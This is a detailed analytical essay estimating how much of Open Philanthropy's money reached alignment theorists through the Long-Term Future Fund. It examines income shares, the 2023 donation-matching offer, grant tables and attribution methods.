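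The $2,583,000 alone does not produce either percentage. It is 35% of $7.4 million, and would be 40 to 45% only if the income were $5.7 to $6.5 million. The published totals suggest that EA Funds also counted other money from Open Philanthropy. Part of the February 2022 grant beyond the $2,583,000 may have gone to the LTFF.

Another possibility is that EA Funds included operating money. Adding half of the $700,000 operating budget to the $2,583,000 brings Open Philanthropy's contribution to just under 40% of $7.4 million, and adding the whole budget brings it to 44%. These results are close to the 40% and 45% figures, but that may be a coincidence. EA Funds had no obvious reason to assign its entire operating budget to the LTFF, and the percentages fall if the operating money also counts toward the fund's total income. Rounding or a slightly different list of donations would explain the gap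 between the two figures just as well.

Both percentages are consistent with EA Funds' statement that most of the LTFF's funding had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy. Even if Open Philanthropy's share was 45%, other donors provided more than half of the money in 2022. The statement also covered the fund's whole history, including the years before it turned to large institutions. By contrast, Open Philanthropy provided more than four-fifths of the EAIF's money in 2022.

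Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's spending in 2022 was smaller than its share of the fund's income, because the LTFF gave away more than it took in. EA Funds' figures for that spending vary. Parikh put the total at about $10 million. The fundraising post gave $12 million, but this may cover a longer period, since Bergal and colleagues reported $12.2 million for the sixteen months to April 2023. Open Philanthropy's $3.0 to $3.3 million would be between a quarter and a third of what the fund spent in 2022. Other donations and the fund's reserves paid for the rest.

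Those reserves may also have included money from Open Philanthropy. If the $2,583,000 was a separate grant that the LTFF received in 2021 and spent in 2022, Open Philanthropy's share of the 2022 spending rises to roughly half. If each grant drew proportionally on all the LTFF's money, about $10,000 to somewhat more than $20,000 of a theorist's $40,000 grant in 2022 may have come from Open Philanthropy.

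The total over the LTFF's lifetime is also uncertain, but it is between $6.5 million and about $11 million based on the available figures. Open Philanthropy provided about $3.0 to $3.3 million in 2022 and later matched donations with another $3.5 million. The LTFF may also have received some or all of the $3.0 million for regranting in early 2023, and about $1 million from the 2022 awards after that year had ended.

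Open Philanthropy's known contributions would therefore make up between a fifth and a third of the nearly $35 million that the LTFF gave away. If the money from the end of 2021 was separate and EA Funds did not count it in 2022, the upper limit rises to about $13 million, or a little under two-fifths.

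## Working out what the 2023 matching offer did

Open Philanthropy made its last known fixed grant for regranting by the LTFF and the EAIF in May 2023. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) gives the amount as $3,370,000, including some operating costs, and describes the grant as following support from February 2023. So the $3,150,000 grant from early that year was probably the February one, and the May grant a separate award. A separate award would also explain two payments, totalling $2,720,000, that match no other grant in Good Ventures' tax return. Another $650,000, equal to the smaller payment, would bring the total to exactly $3,370,000.

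Open Philanthropy did not publish the LTFF's share of this grant. If the LTFF received nearly all of it, Open Philanthropy's maximum total contribution to the fund rises from about $11 million to about $14 million, or two-fifths of everything the LTFF gave away. If the money from the end of 2021 was also a separate grant, the maximum rises to about $16 million.

### The terms of the offer

On 2 August 2023, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would match other people's donations to the LTFF and the EAIF instead of giving the two funds another fixed grant. For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million per fund. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the aim was to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them. Open Philanthropy did not commit to matching donations after the six months, but might continue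 to do so at a lower rate.

It is unclear whether the offer was a cut. Open Philanthropy had awarded EA Funds about $6.5 million in the first half of 2023. Under the offer, it would pay up to $7 million over six months, but the full amount only if other donors gave the funds $3.5 million.

The match also had conditions. EA Funds did not list them, but said they would show whether the funds were operating much as before. If a fund did something outside the conditions, Open Philanthropy would not automatically match donations for it. EA Funds mentioned no condition about alignment theory or any other kind of research, so the LTFF could presumably keep supporting theorists as usual without losing the match.

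Open Philanthropy would not match donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism, long-term causes and existential risk reduction. Zabel was concerned that matching such donors would make the funds more dependent on the field's existing major funders. One donor within these limits could still have filled both matches by giving $3.5 million.

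### The cap in the fundraising sums

The LTFF's managers thought they could spend $1 million a month on good projects, or $6 million over the six months. Judging by recent donations, Parikh expected the public to give about $120,000 a month. The match would raise this to $360,000, leaving the fund $640,000 a month short.

Parikh divided the shortfall by three because each donated dollar would bring the fund three dollars. He concluded that another $213,000 a month in donations, or about $1.27 million over six months, would close the gap. But this calculation did not account for the cap on the match. Donors would have given about $2 million in total, and fully matching that would have taken $4 million, which is $500,000 more than Open Philanthropy had offered.

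Open Philanthropy would reach its matching limit once donors had given $1.75 million. The LTFF would then have $5.25 million, and further donations would not be matched. Donors therefore had to give $2.5 million to reach the $6 million target. The cap did not affect the EAIF's calculation, because its smaller target of $4.8 million required only $1.6 million from donors.

EA Funds (2023) took the cap into account in its fundraising post of 29 August and added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of operating costs, which raised the target to $6.2 million. Of that, donors would provide $2.7 million, about $950,000 of it unmatched, and Open Philanthropy would provide $3.5 million.

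| Six-month scenario for the LTFF | Other donors | Open Philanthropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations continue at the recent rate | $0.72 million | $1.44 million | $2.16 million |
| 2 August plan, ignoring the cap | $2.0 million | $4.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 2 August plan, with the cap | $2.0 million | $3.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Donors give just enough to fill the match | $1.75 million | $3.5 million | $5.25 million |
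| 29 August target | $2.7 million | $3.5 million | $6.2 million |

The LTFF now needed about $2 million more than it expected donors to give anyway, compared with the $1.27 million in the first announcement.

### How much donors gave

By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, more than Parikh had expected from the public in the whole six months. With the match, this came to $3.3 million, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. On 21 December the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) announced that donors had filled the match. Its online tally showed $3.34 million of the $3.5 million, but staff understood that a few uncounted donations would cover the difference.

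The EAIF was much less successful on the same terms. Its match stood at $1.3 million on 21 December, and EA Funds did not expect donors to fill it by the end-of-January deadline. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024), Open Philanthropy eventually matched about $1 million of donations. It therefore contributed about $2 million and kept the other $1.5 million it had offered.

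A generous match was evidently not enough by itself to attract donors. The LTFF may have benefited from growing interest in AI safety, or from its staff's efforts to explain how they would use extra money. They published a detailed explanation in August, whereas the EAIF did not publish its equivalent until October.

### Whether the December 2023 grant was the match

Open Philanthropy's $5,026,513 grant of December 2023 was probably the match payment, although Good Ventures does not mention the match in its description of the grant. Open Philanthropy had said it was replacing fixed grants with matching, so it had little other reason to award money for regranting at that time. The amount also looks more like it was calculated from actual donations than agreed in advance.

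The grant's size is about right too. As of 21 December, the two matches totalled about $227,000 less than the grant.

The final figures fit less well. If Open Philanthropy owed the EAIF about $2 million, the two matches came to $5.5 million, roughly $470,000 more than the whole December grant. The gap would be wider if the grant also covered operating costs. The next grant for operations, in January 2025, was $602,000, according to Open Philanthropy. If the December grant included a similar amount, only about $925,000 was left for the EAIF, slightly less than the roughly $1 million needed to match the donations it had received by mid-September.

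The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy set the amount before the EAIF's match closed and paid the remainder later. The December grant would then have covered all of the LTFF's match and part of the EAIF's. This is an inference from the dates and amounts, since Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown.

### More of the money, less of the control

Open Philanthropy and EA Funds wanted the LTFF to become more independent, but Open Philanthropy supplied $2 of every $3 in matched money. Once donors had filled the match, its share was $3.5 million of $5.25 million. Even if the LTFF had raised the full $6.2 million, Open Philanthropy would have provided 56% of it, compared with 40 to 45% of the fund's income in 2022. The fund probably depended on Open Philanthropy for money more during those six months than it had before.

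However, other donors now decided whether Open Philanthropy paid. When Open Philanthropy gave fixed grants, it chose the amount according to its own view of the fund. Under the match, an outside donor had to think the LTFF was worth $1 before Open Philanthropy paid $2. The EAIF's result suggests that the match really did transfer control, because Open Philanthropy kept the matching money that the EAIF's donors didn't give enough to claim.

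The transfer was limited because Open Philanthropy still set the rate, the cap, the deadline and the conditions, and could decline to offer another match. EA Funds described the arrangement as an intermediate step while it looked for a broader group of donors, but one reader suspected it was a parting grant.

The match may also have changed how the LTFF's managers treated applicants. Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, explained in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2023) that Open Philanthropy had not wanted to fund organisations directly and then fund them again through the LTFF. The managers had therefore spent less time evaluating organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported, and Zhang hoped matching would remove this problem. The practice had not applied to individuals, so it would have mattered more to a theoretical research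 group than to a theorist working alone.

More generally, Parikh had noticed that some managers believed they should defer to Open Philanthropy's views more than Parikh or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker responsible for EA Funds thought necessary. Matching removed one reason to defer, since Open Philanthropy would no longer decide how much to give by judging the fund's recent choices.

### Whether a donation added to the fund

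EA Funds also argued that the match made donations less fungible. Suppose there is no match, the LTFF needs $3 million, and Open Philanthropy plans to cover whatever other donors do not. If the public gives $1 million, Open Philanthropy gives $2 million. If someone then donates another $100,000, Open Philanthropy can reduce its grant to $1.9 million. The LTFF still has $3 million, and the extra $100,000 has in effect paid for Open Philanthropy's other projects.

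With the 2:1 match, the same $100,000 would bring in another $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF would end up with $300,000 more, whereas before the match it might have gained nothing. This mattered to people who gave to the LTFF because they preferred its judgement to Open Philanthropy's.

EA Funds said that Open Philanthropy could have reduced its fixed grants in this way, but gave no example. Open Philanthropy may have done so at the end of 2021, when it seems to have topped up the Survival and Flourishing Fund's gift to a round $4 million.

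The match protected donors from this only up to the cap. The LTFF wanted to raise about $950,000 in donations beyond the cap, and Open Philanthropy could have taken those donations into account when deciding whether to support the fund again.

Without public donations, Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on other grants in its longtermist portfolio, which funds work meant to improve the distant future. On a fundraising page for the LTFF, Zhang was reasonably confident that the fund would not have received this money otherwise. But Zhang warned that a matched donation might do much less than three times the good of an unmatched one.

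A matched donation of $1 gives the LTFF $3 but takes $2 away from Open Philanthropy's other grants. If a dollar spent on those grants is worth *v* times as much as a dollar spent by the LTFF, the donation's overall value is 3 − 2*v*. Zhang worked through two cases in the discussion under the August fundraising post by the forum users Linch and calebp. A donor who thinks Open Philanthropy's dollars are 90% as valuable as the LTFF's should value a $1 donation at $1.20, while one who thinks they are 10% as valuable should value it at $2.80.

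If the two funders spend money equally well, the match adds nothing to the value of the original $1. If Open Philanthropy's other grants are more than one and a half times as valuable per dollar as the fund's, the donation does harm overall.

Someone who wanted to support alignment theory could use the same reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that the LTFF spent 10% of its money on theory and Open Philanthropy spent 2% of its other longtermist grants on it. A matched $1 donation would send 30 cents to theorists through the LTFF and take 4 cents from theorists elsewhere, a net gain of 26 cents. Without the match, the gain would be 10 cents. But if both funders spent 10% on theory, the gain would be 10 cents with or without the match. How much the match did for theorists depends on how much larger a share of its money the LTFF spent on theory than Open Philanthropy did in its other longtermist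 grants.

### Grants on hold

The LTFF was already short of money when EA Funds announced the match. According to its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), the fund had spent about $1 million a month from March to May and had $992,870 left on 3 July. Its managers were unsure how much money would come in, so they put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants they considered good enough to fund. Bergal expected to make several of these grants once the fundraising was over.

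Some applicants did not know about the hold. One person who applied at the end of April reported sending two emails over four months without a reply, and fund staff apologised.

The shortage also raised the standard for new applications. An LTFF manager scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers sometimes added their own scores, and the fund approved applications with a high enough average. In the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*, Zhang and Parikh wrote that the required average was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. They estimated that returning to 2.5 would take about $5 million over six months, and returning to 2.0 would take $7.5 million.

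To show donors what each amount would buy, Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score and wrote fictional examples based on them. With only $100,000, the fund might pay a highly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science $55,000 to look for new ways advanced models could fail. The only example in agent foundations, MIRI's field, appeared once the budget reached $7.5 million. It was an $85,000 grant to a computer science graduate who had achieved little with earlier funding to learn about machine-learning safety. The low ranking could be due to that record as easily as to the subject, so the examples do not show that the LTFF cut theory first.

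Some experimental work also went unfunded. In November the Long-Term Future Fund described some of the most promising projects it had recently turned down, changing the details. One applicant wanted $25,000 to continue alignment and interpretability research on a language model that played chess.

The managers disagreed somewhat about how much money the fund needed. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen. Many were for people who had just finished the MATS training programme and needed money soon to continue their research. But he was unsure about the value of raising more than about $2 million. Lawrence Chan, who had just reviewed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them and thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million.

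Parikh guessed that $100 at the end of August was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later. Tyler Maule, a reader, found this implausible because the LTFF could pay half of each grant immediately and the rest when larger donors arrived. Zhang replied that independent researchers already found it hard to live on twelve-month grants. With only three months of guaranteed pay, many would spend much of their time looking for other work, and some would leave for universities or companies. This would have been especially hard for theorists working alone, who mainly needed a salary.

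Open Philanthropy did not automatically take over the grants that the LTFF could not afford. In the September question session, Habryka estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, and doubted that Open Philanthropy had enough people to handle them as well. Parikh's impression was that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but could not fund. Zhang added that holding applications and referring them to other funders slowed the LTFF's replies. The average applicant was already waiting about two months.

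By mid-September the LTFF could afford everything it would have funded with a $1 million budget and about half of what it would have added with $5 million. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that the required score peaked around then, and that donations and the match later let the fund lower it to about its early 2023 level. It attributed some of the increases in the score to "liquidity issues" within the fund. The timing of the match may have contributed, because if Good Ventures paid nothing until December, the LTFF had to wait months for two-thirds of the money it had raised in August and September.

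The LTFF paid out $5.36 million between May 2023 and March 2024, or about $490,000 a month, roughly half its target. It approved 19% of applications in that period, compared with 30% in the year to March 2023, although it received almost the same number of applications per month. The higher standard probably accounts for much of the drop, but the figures do not show whether theorists lost more grants than other applicants.

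## Estimating how much of the money reached theorists

The LTFF published long lists of its grants but did not sort them by type of research. When a reader of its April 2023 recommendations asked how the money was divided among causes, a staff member had no good figures. Estimating how much of Open Philanthropy's money reached theorists therefore requires going through the lists, deciding which grants were for theory, and working out what share of each one Open Philanthropy paid for.

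Three payout reports cover the relevant years. Bergal and colleagues report totals of $2,081,577 for the second half of 2021 and $12.16 million for January 2022 to April 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report $5,363,105 for May 2023 to March 2024. The three totals add up to $19.6 million, more than half of all the money the fund ever gave away.

The web version of the same report, *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), gives the middle figure as $12.6 million in its heading but $12.16 million in its text. The $12.16 million is the better figure to use because the text describes it as the amount paid. Using $12.6 million instead would lower theory's share by at most about half a percentage point.

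### Rules for the two counts

A grant belongs in the strict count if the fund's published description shows that the money was mainly for original alignment research using concepts, mathematics or proof. The broad count adds two kinds of grant:

- research that mixes theory with experiments, or that deals with a usually theoretical subject without making the method clear
- training, events and explanatory writing that serve theory.

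Both counts include each qualifying grant in full, because the fund did not say how grantees divided their time. Both exclude grants that the LTFF did not pay from its own money. A grant whose description mentions only "alignment research" is included only if the grantee was already known mainly for conceptual work, and then only in the broad count.

A grant's subject does not determine whether it counts as theory. In early 2022 ARC ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. The contest was theoretical work, since entrants proposed solutions on paper. A year later the LTFF gave four people $167,480 to work on the same problem by extending an experiment to find a pattern inside a language model that corresponds to truth. That project belongs in neither count because it was empirical.

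### Where the main grants fall

Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 grant of April 2023 clearly belongs in the strict count. It paid half of Kosoy's stipend for two years of work on the learning-theoretic agenda, and MIRI paid the other half.

Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant, from the same month, was for a year's work on shard theory and on interpretability of models trained by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with rewards. Shard theory is a set of ideas about how training gives a system many small, situation-dependent values. The fund did not publish a split between the two subjects, so by subject the grant fits only the broad count. The totals exclude it, though, because the LTFF had approved but not yet paid it when Bergal and colleagues reported it. A separate $115,411 grant to Turner's team belongs in neither count because it was for experiments on controlling a model's internal decisions.

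Adam Shimi received $17,355 in late 2021 to supplement an earlier grant for independent alignment research. The description does not mention theory, but Shimi was known mostly for conceptual work, so the grant goes into the broad count.

Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with John Wentworth, a theorist the LTFF had often funded. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the application, had little information about Eziz but wanted more people to work with Wentworth. The grant counts as training because it paid for Eziz to learn to do theory.

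The largest theory-related grant of late 2021 was $305,000 for the PIBBSS fellowship, a summer programme that pairs researchers from other fields with AI safety mentors. A fellow might look for connections between evolution and AI safety. Much of this work is conceptual, but the grant belongs only in the broad count because it paid for a training programme and the fellows chose varied projects. Evan Hubinger, the manager who evaluated the grant, worried that fellows might not stay in AI safety. Three later grants brought the programme's total to about $689,000, more than a fifth of the broad count.

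The broad count also includes the retreat for the winners of ARC's contest, as an event. Bergal's write-up gives its cost as $54,543, but the list in the same report gives $72,000. The totals below use the larger figure.

MATS is the most generous inclusion in the broad count. In June 2022 the LTFF gave the training programme $316,000, in a grant whose description mentioned increasing the number of alignment theorists, and another $27,000 for past management. The mentors included Wentworth, but also people who mainly studied trained models. Without these two grants, the broad count for that period would fall by $343,000, or almost a fifth.

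Only 14 grants meet the strict rule:

| Grantee | Date | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Petersen | August 2022 | $20,815 | Foundations of agency |
| John Wentworth | September 2022 | $180,000 | Natural abstractions |
| Daniel Herrmann | October 2022 | $64,000 | Embedded agency |
| Matthias Georg Mayer | November 2022 | $24,000 | Finding meaningful concepts in computational systems |
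| Johannes C. Mayer | November 2022 | $24,000 | Defining goals and wants for computational systems |
| Alex Altair | February 2023 | $8,000 | A framework for optimisation |
| Tamsin Leake | February 2023 | $30,000 | Formal alignment and agent foundations |
| Matt MacDermott | March 2023 | $24,000 | Agent foundations |
| Andrey Tumas | March 2023 | $30,000 | Theory of interpretable world models |
| Vanessa Kosoy | April 2023 | $100,000 | Learning-theoretic agenda |
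| Thomas Kwa | October 2023 | $14,880 | Goodhart effects |
| Drake Thomas | October 2023 | $14,880 | Goodhart effects |
| Cole Wyeth | November 2023 | $50,000 | Extensions of AIXI |
| John Wentworth | January 2024 | $200,000 | Natural abstractions |

Wentworth investigates whether different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. Herrmann studies how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Wyeth was trying to extend AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, to agents that can reason about themselves. Kwa and Thomas studied what happens when someone optimises an imperfect measure whose errors are occasionally extreme. The fund's public grants database records their two grants as a single $29,760 grant to Kwa, so anyone who combines the lists could easily count the money twice.

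Wentworth's two grants make up almost half of the strict total. The total includes so few grants that a handful of uncertain cases could change it substantially. In autumn 2022 the fund gave Garrett Baker $96,000 and an anonymous researcher $80,000 for alignment research, without giving further detail. It also gave Jeremy Gillen $40,000 to work on alignment problems in one kind of reinforcement learning, without saying how. If all three were doing theory, the strict count for that period would rise by more than two-fifths.

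The totals, to the nearest thousand dollars, are:

| Period | Strict count | Mixed or unclear research | Training, events and explanation | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2021 | $0 | $17,000 | $350,000 | $367,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $505,000 | $555,000 | $829,000 | $1,889,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $280,000 | $413,000 | $109,000 | $802,000 |

Strictly theoretical research received 4% of the money in the middle period and 5% in the last. On the broad count, theory received 18%, 16% and 15% across the three periods. The shares are fairly steady, but the makeup of the broad one changed. Until April 2023, most of the money included only in the broad count went to training and events. After that, more went to mixed research, including work on singular learning theory and on mathematical descriptions of how neural networks divide into modules.

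### Grants that can distort the count

The figure for late 2021 is zero partly because a private funder paid the $50,000 grant that the LTFF recommended for Wentworth that year. The LTFF listed the grant among the highlights of its report but didn't pay it, because the fund's managers thought such open-ended research might fall outside what they could support as a charity. They planned to make similar grants themselves in future, and later made two to Wentworth.

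The fund's published total may include the private money. Bergal and colleagues count 34 grantees for late 2021. They describe 32 grants and mention two more that the recipients wanted left out, so the 34 must include Wentworth and another privately funded person. If the dollar total includes them too, the LTFF itself paid about $1.97 million. The described grants fall well short of the total, which implies that the two omitted grants were worth between about $306,000 and $416,000.

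Other grants came before Open Philanthropy's first known gift to the fund, at the end of 2021, so Open Philanthropy could not have paid for them. The LTFF had given Kosoy a similar amount in late 2020 and had supported Turner since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers $1,650,795 in grants, and Bergal and colleagues report another $982,469 through July. Kosoy's two grants were for similar work, but only the one from 2023 can count as indirect support from Open Philanthropy.

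Unreported grants are a bigger problem because they can't be classified. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees whose grants totaled $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish reports. That is 11% of the $13.0 million the managers recommended in the period, or nearly 12% of what the fund paid. In the following period, 13 grantees made the same request, and their grants came to $529,819, about 10% of the total. The published lists also include anonymous grants, but these have a stated purpose and can be classified.

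The missing grants may include a larger or smaller share of theory than the rest. In the discussion under the report, fund staff said that only a small minority of requests for privacy came from people whose research might be dangerous to publish. Some early-career applicants did not want to be publicly associated with effective altruism. Neither reason suggests that the fund was hiding a large theory programme, and the missing grants in the middle period averaged only about $27,000.

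The published lists have smaller faults too. Habryka's write-up of Turner's grant mentions an earlier grant of $31,500 in 2022 that is missing from that year's list. The list for the last period runs a month too long, into April 2024. The fund's total of 141 grants is correct only if the April grants are counted, so the broad count includes them. One of the April grants was $100,000 for Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI safety.

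### From theory grants to Open Philanthropy's share

The calculation multiplies three numbers:

**indirect support = grants paid × share going to theory × Open Philanthropy's share of income**

A grant to a single theorist counts entirely as funding for theory. Open Philanthropy supplied 40 to 45% of the fund's money in 2022, which would make its share of Kosoy's $100,000 grant $40,000 to $45,000. The grant was made in April 2023, so this estimate assumes that the fund's mix of donors had not changed much since 2022.

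The estimate also assumes that each grant drew on that year's income. Open Philanthropy's contribution was perhaps a quarter to a third of the fund's 2022 spending, which would reduce its part of Kosoy's grant to between $25,000 and $33,000. But Open Philanthropy had also been a major donor to MIRI, which paid the other half of Kosoy's stipend, so a full account would have to trace that money too.

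For the whole period from January 2022 to April 2023, the low estimate combines the strict count with the 40% share:

$12.16 million × 4.15% × 40% = about $202,000

The high estimate uses the broad count and the 45% share, and comes to about $850,000.

The last period needs a different percentage because of the match. Open Philanthropy supplied between 56% (if donors reached the fund's target) and two-thirds (if they stopped at the cap) of the money from that fundraising. Neither figure covers all of the fund's income for the eleven months. For example, the fund made its May to July grants before the match began, and may have paid for them partly with Open Philanthropy's earlier fixed grants.

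Open Philanthropy's share is hardest to estimate for late 2021. If the fund paid its grants before the year-end gifts arrived, Open Philanthropy contributed nothing to them. But the managers had already applied to institutions for more money, and may have spent more freely because they hoped to get it. Open Philanthropy provided 55% of the $4.7 million the fund is known to have received from institutions in 2021. Including smaller donations would lower that share, so 55% is an upper limit.

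| Period | Open Philanthropy's share | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2021 | 0 to 55% | $0 | $200,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 40 to 45% | $200,000 | $850,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 56 to 67% | $160,000 | $530,000 |

From January 2022 to March 2024, Open Philanthropy indirectly gave between about $360,000 and $1.4 million to alignment theory. Most of the range comes from the definition of theory, since the estimates using the strict count run only from $360,000 to about $410,000. Adding the $200,000 from 2021 would risk counting the same gift twice, because EA Funds may have included it in the 2022 percentage.

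If the unreported grants went to theory as often as the others, the high estimate would rise to about $1.55 million. Using Open Philanthropy's share of spending in the middle period instead of its share of income would reduce the low estimate to about $280,000.

A rougher calculation multiplies Open Philanthropy's total funding of the LTFF by the share that went to theory. Open Philanthropy gave the fund between $6.5 million and $16 million over its lifetime, depending on how the joint grants were divided. Theory received $260,000 if its share was 4% of the lower total, and about $2.5 million if it was 16% of the higher one. The upper estimate is much higher than in the previous calculation because it assumes that the LTFF received nearly all of the uncertain money. The lower estimates are close, and by both calculations strictly theoretical research received hundreds of thousands of dollars,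 unless the uncertain grants were large and went mostly to the LTFF.

### Three ways to attribute pooled money

The formula gives each donor credit for a grant in proportion to the donor's share of the fund's income. It is useful for the accounting question of whose money theorists were living on. The donors' shares add up to 100%, and nobody has to guess what would have happened otherwise.

Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka started, uses a similar rule to pay for grants. According to EA Funds, it splits the cost of a project among the donors supporting it in proportion to how much each is giving away. A donor giving away $6 million would pay $40,000 towards a $60,000 project, and one giving away $3 million would pay $20,000. But those donors have each indicated, through the evaluators they chose to rely on, that they want to fund the project. Open Philanthropy had no such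 say over individual LTFF grants, so its proportional share of Kosoy's stipend is not evidence of whether it wanted to support Kosoy.

Another approach is to estimate what theorists would have lost without Open Philanthropy's money by asking which grants the LTFF could not have made. This attributes each grant to Open Philanthropy either in full or not at all. Without Open Philanthropy, Kosoy would have received either the full $100,000 or nothing, so the amount attributed to Open Philanthropy is either zero or $100,000, rather than the $40,000 to $45,000 given by the formula.

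Bergal and colleagues provide a way to estimate the overall loss. They calculated that under their higher standard from the end of 2022, they would have rejected 28% of the grants they made earlier that year. If those grants were of average size, losing Open Philanthropy's share of the 2022 spending would have forced them to cut about as much.

In 2022 the fund gave $313,000 to strictly theoretical research, or about $1.4 million if theory is counted broadly. If theory grants scored about as well as the others, a 28% cut in funding would have reduced theory funding by between $88,000 and $400,000. The proportional method gives $125,000 to $640,000 for the same year.

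The fund did not publish scores for individual grants, so theory could have lost more or less than this. Well-known researchers would probably have kept their funding. Habryka thought the grants to Turner were among the LTFF's best in recent years, despite doubting the research directions, and considered Wentworth's work some of the most promising in the field. Kosoy's grant came after the standard had already risen once. Beginners were more likely to lose funding, including people who wanted a few months to study Kosoy's mathematics or to find out whether they were suited to theoretical research. Most of the grants to beginners appear only in the broad count.

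Another donor might also have made up the loss. Money was plentiful for most of 2022, while the FTX Future Fund was still operating, and the LTFF had found private funders for some of its grants in 2021. In late 2023 a replacement would have been much harder to find. Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match equaled about 65% of what the fund paid out between May 2023 and March 2024. A cut of that size would have affected many grantees who weren't beginners, and might have threatened even Wentworth's $200,000.

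The shares of theory funding that would have been lost without each donor do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose a theorist's grant barely met the fund's standard, and the fund would have dropped it if either of two large donors had pulled out. The grant depended on each donor's money, so adding the two donors' losses together would count it twice and overstate the fund's spending on theory.

Another approach is to compare the LTFF with what Open Philanthropy would have funded instead. This is the right way to judge whether its support for the fund left theory better off. According to EA Funds, the matching money would probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, so the calculation has to subtract any part of those grants that would have supported theory.

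During the match, about 5% of the LTFF's money went to strictly theoretical research, which amounts to roughly $183,000 of Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million. Theorists gained about $113,000 overall if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent 2% of the same money on theory, but lost about $27,000 if it would have spent 6%.

The actual share of Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio that went to theory is unknown. The two grants to ARC in 2022 equalled about 6% of the $25 million that Ajeya Cotra estimated Open Philanthropy had recommended for technical safety that year. But ARC also tested models, and the portfolio also covered biosecurity, policy and community building, so theory's share was probably a good deal lower. Theorists therefore probably gained something from the match, though less than the $183,000.

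This comparison concerns theory as a whole. The people who benefited would mostly have been different, because few LTFF grantees had an obvious alternative at Open Philanthropy. Zhang and colleagues record that Habryka expected most LTFF grantees would, if they had applied to Open Philanthropy instead, have waited months for an answer or received a quick suggestion to try funders such as the LTFF. There were exceptions, such as the $44,552 the LTFF gave in late 2021 to add to an Open Philanthropy grant for people learning to build alignment infrastructure.

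### Small beside the direct grants

Open Philanthropy gave far more to theoretical organisations directly. Its grants to MIRI and ARC came to about $16.1 million, compared with an estimated $360,000 to $1.4 million that reached theory through the LTFF. The figures cover different years, and neither organisation spent all of the money on theory. But the two ARC grants from 2022 totalled $1.5 million, slightly more than the high estimate for the LTFF over the next two-plus years.

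The same is true of training. Open Philanthropy gave MATS $1.5 million for one cohort in November 2022. Open Philanthropy's proportional share of the LTFF's two grants to MATS in June 2022 was about $150,000.

Every LTFF grant in the strict count paid for an individual's research, and half were for less than $30,000. Open Philanthropy's share of a typical grant was somewhere between $11,000 and $18,000, compared with $265,000 for its smaller grant to ARC.

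## Testing whether the arrangement was delegation

A few hundred thousand dollars could have been a deliberate contribution to theory, even though it is a small sum for Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy was delegating theory, four things should be true: it intended the LTFF to support theorists, it knew that the fund did, it left the choice of theorists to the fund's managers, and those managers reached people it would not or could not fund itself. If its support was incidental, the first should be false, whether or not the others are true. If it was abstaining from theory, it should have objected once it learned about the theory grants.

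### Intent

The purposes Open Philanthropy published for the grants don't mention theory. Claire Zabel, whose team made the grants, explained more in a statement that EA Funds published in August 2023 alongside the announcement of the match. She wrote that the LTFF and the EAIF had "historically supported projects we often thought seemed valuable but didn't encounter ourselves". Open Philanthropy also wanted to encourage other grantmakers in its fields "to guard against our own potential blindspots", while keeping most of its support for the projects it thought best.

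This comes close to the definition of delegation, and it includes two reasons for using an intermediary. The LTFF heard from people Open Philanthropy never met, and it might see value where Open Philanthropy saw none. Either reason could apply to a theorist. Someone working alone on proofs might have no contact with Open Philanthropy, and someone with a general theory of agents might be working on the kind of problem its staff underrated.

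Zabel was writing about both funds, and Open Philanthropy offered both the same match for the same reasons. Open Philanthropy therefore expected the same benefits from a fund that had little to do with alignment research as from one that supported theorists.

Zabel's statement also came late, when Open Philanthropy had been giving to the LTFF since about the end of 2021 and Zabel was explaining why it would now match donations instead. Zabel warned readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement of either fund, because it was meant to add to the money of outsiders who had judged the funds for themselves. The remark about valuable projects describes past experience, so it is some evidence of why Open Philanthropy kept giving, but weaker evidence of why it started.

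In a 2022 post, Claire Zabel described the aims of the team, which then had four members, including Asya Bergal. The team wanted more people to work on the long-term future and to be well placed to do so. Unlike Open Philanthropy's other longtermist teams, it was not trying to make direct progress on problems such as alignment. It had committed about $17 million in 2019 and about $60 million in 2021. When Zabel wrote, it had already committed more than $65 million for 2022, a fairly small part of which was for regranting programmes.

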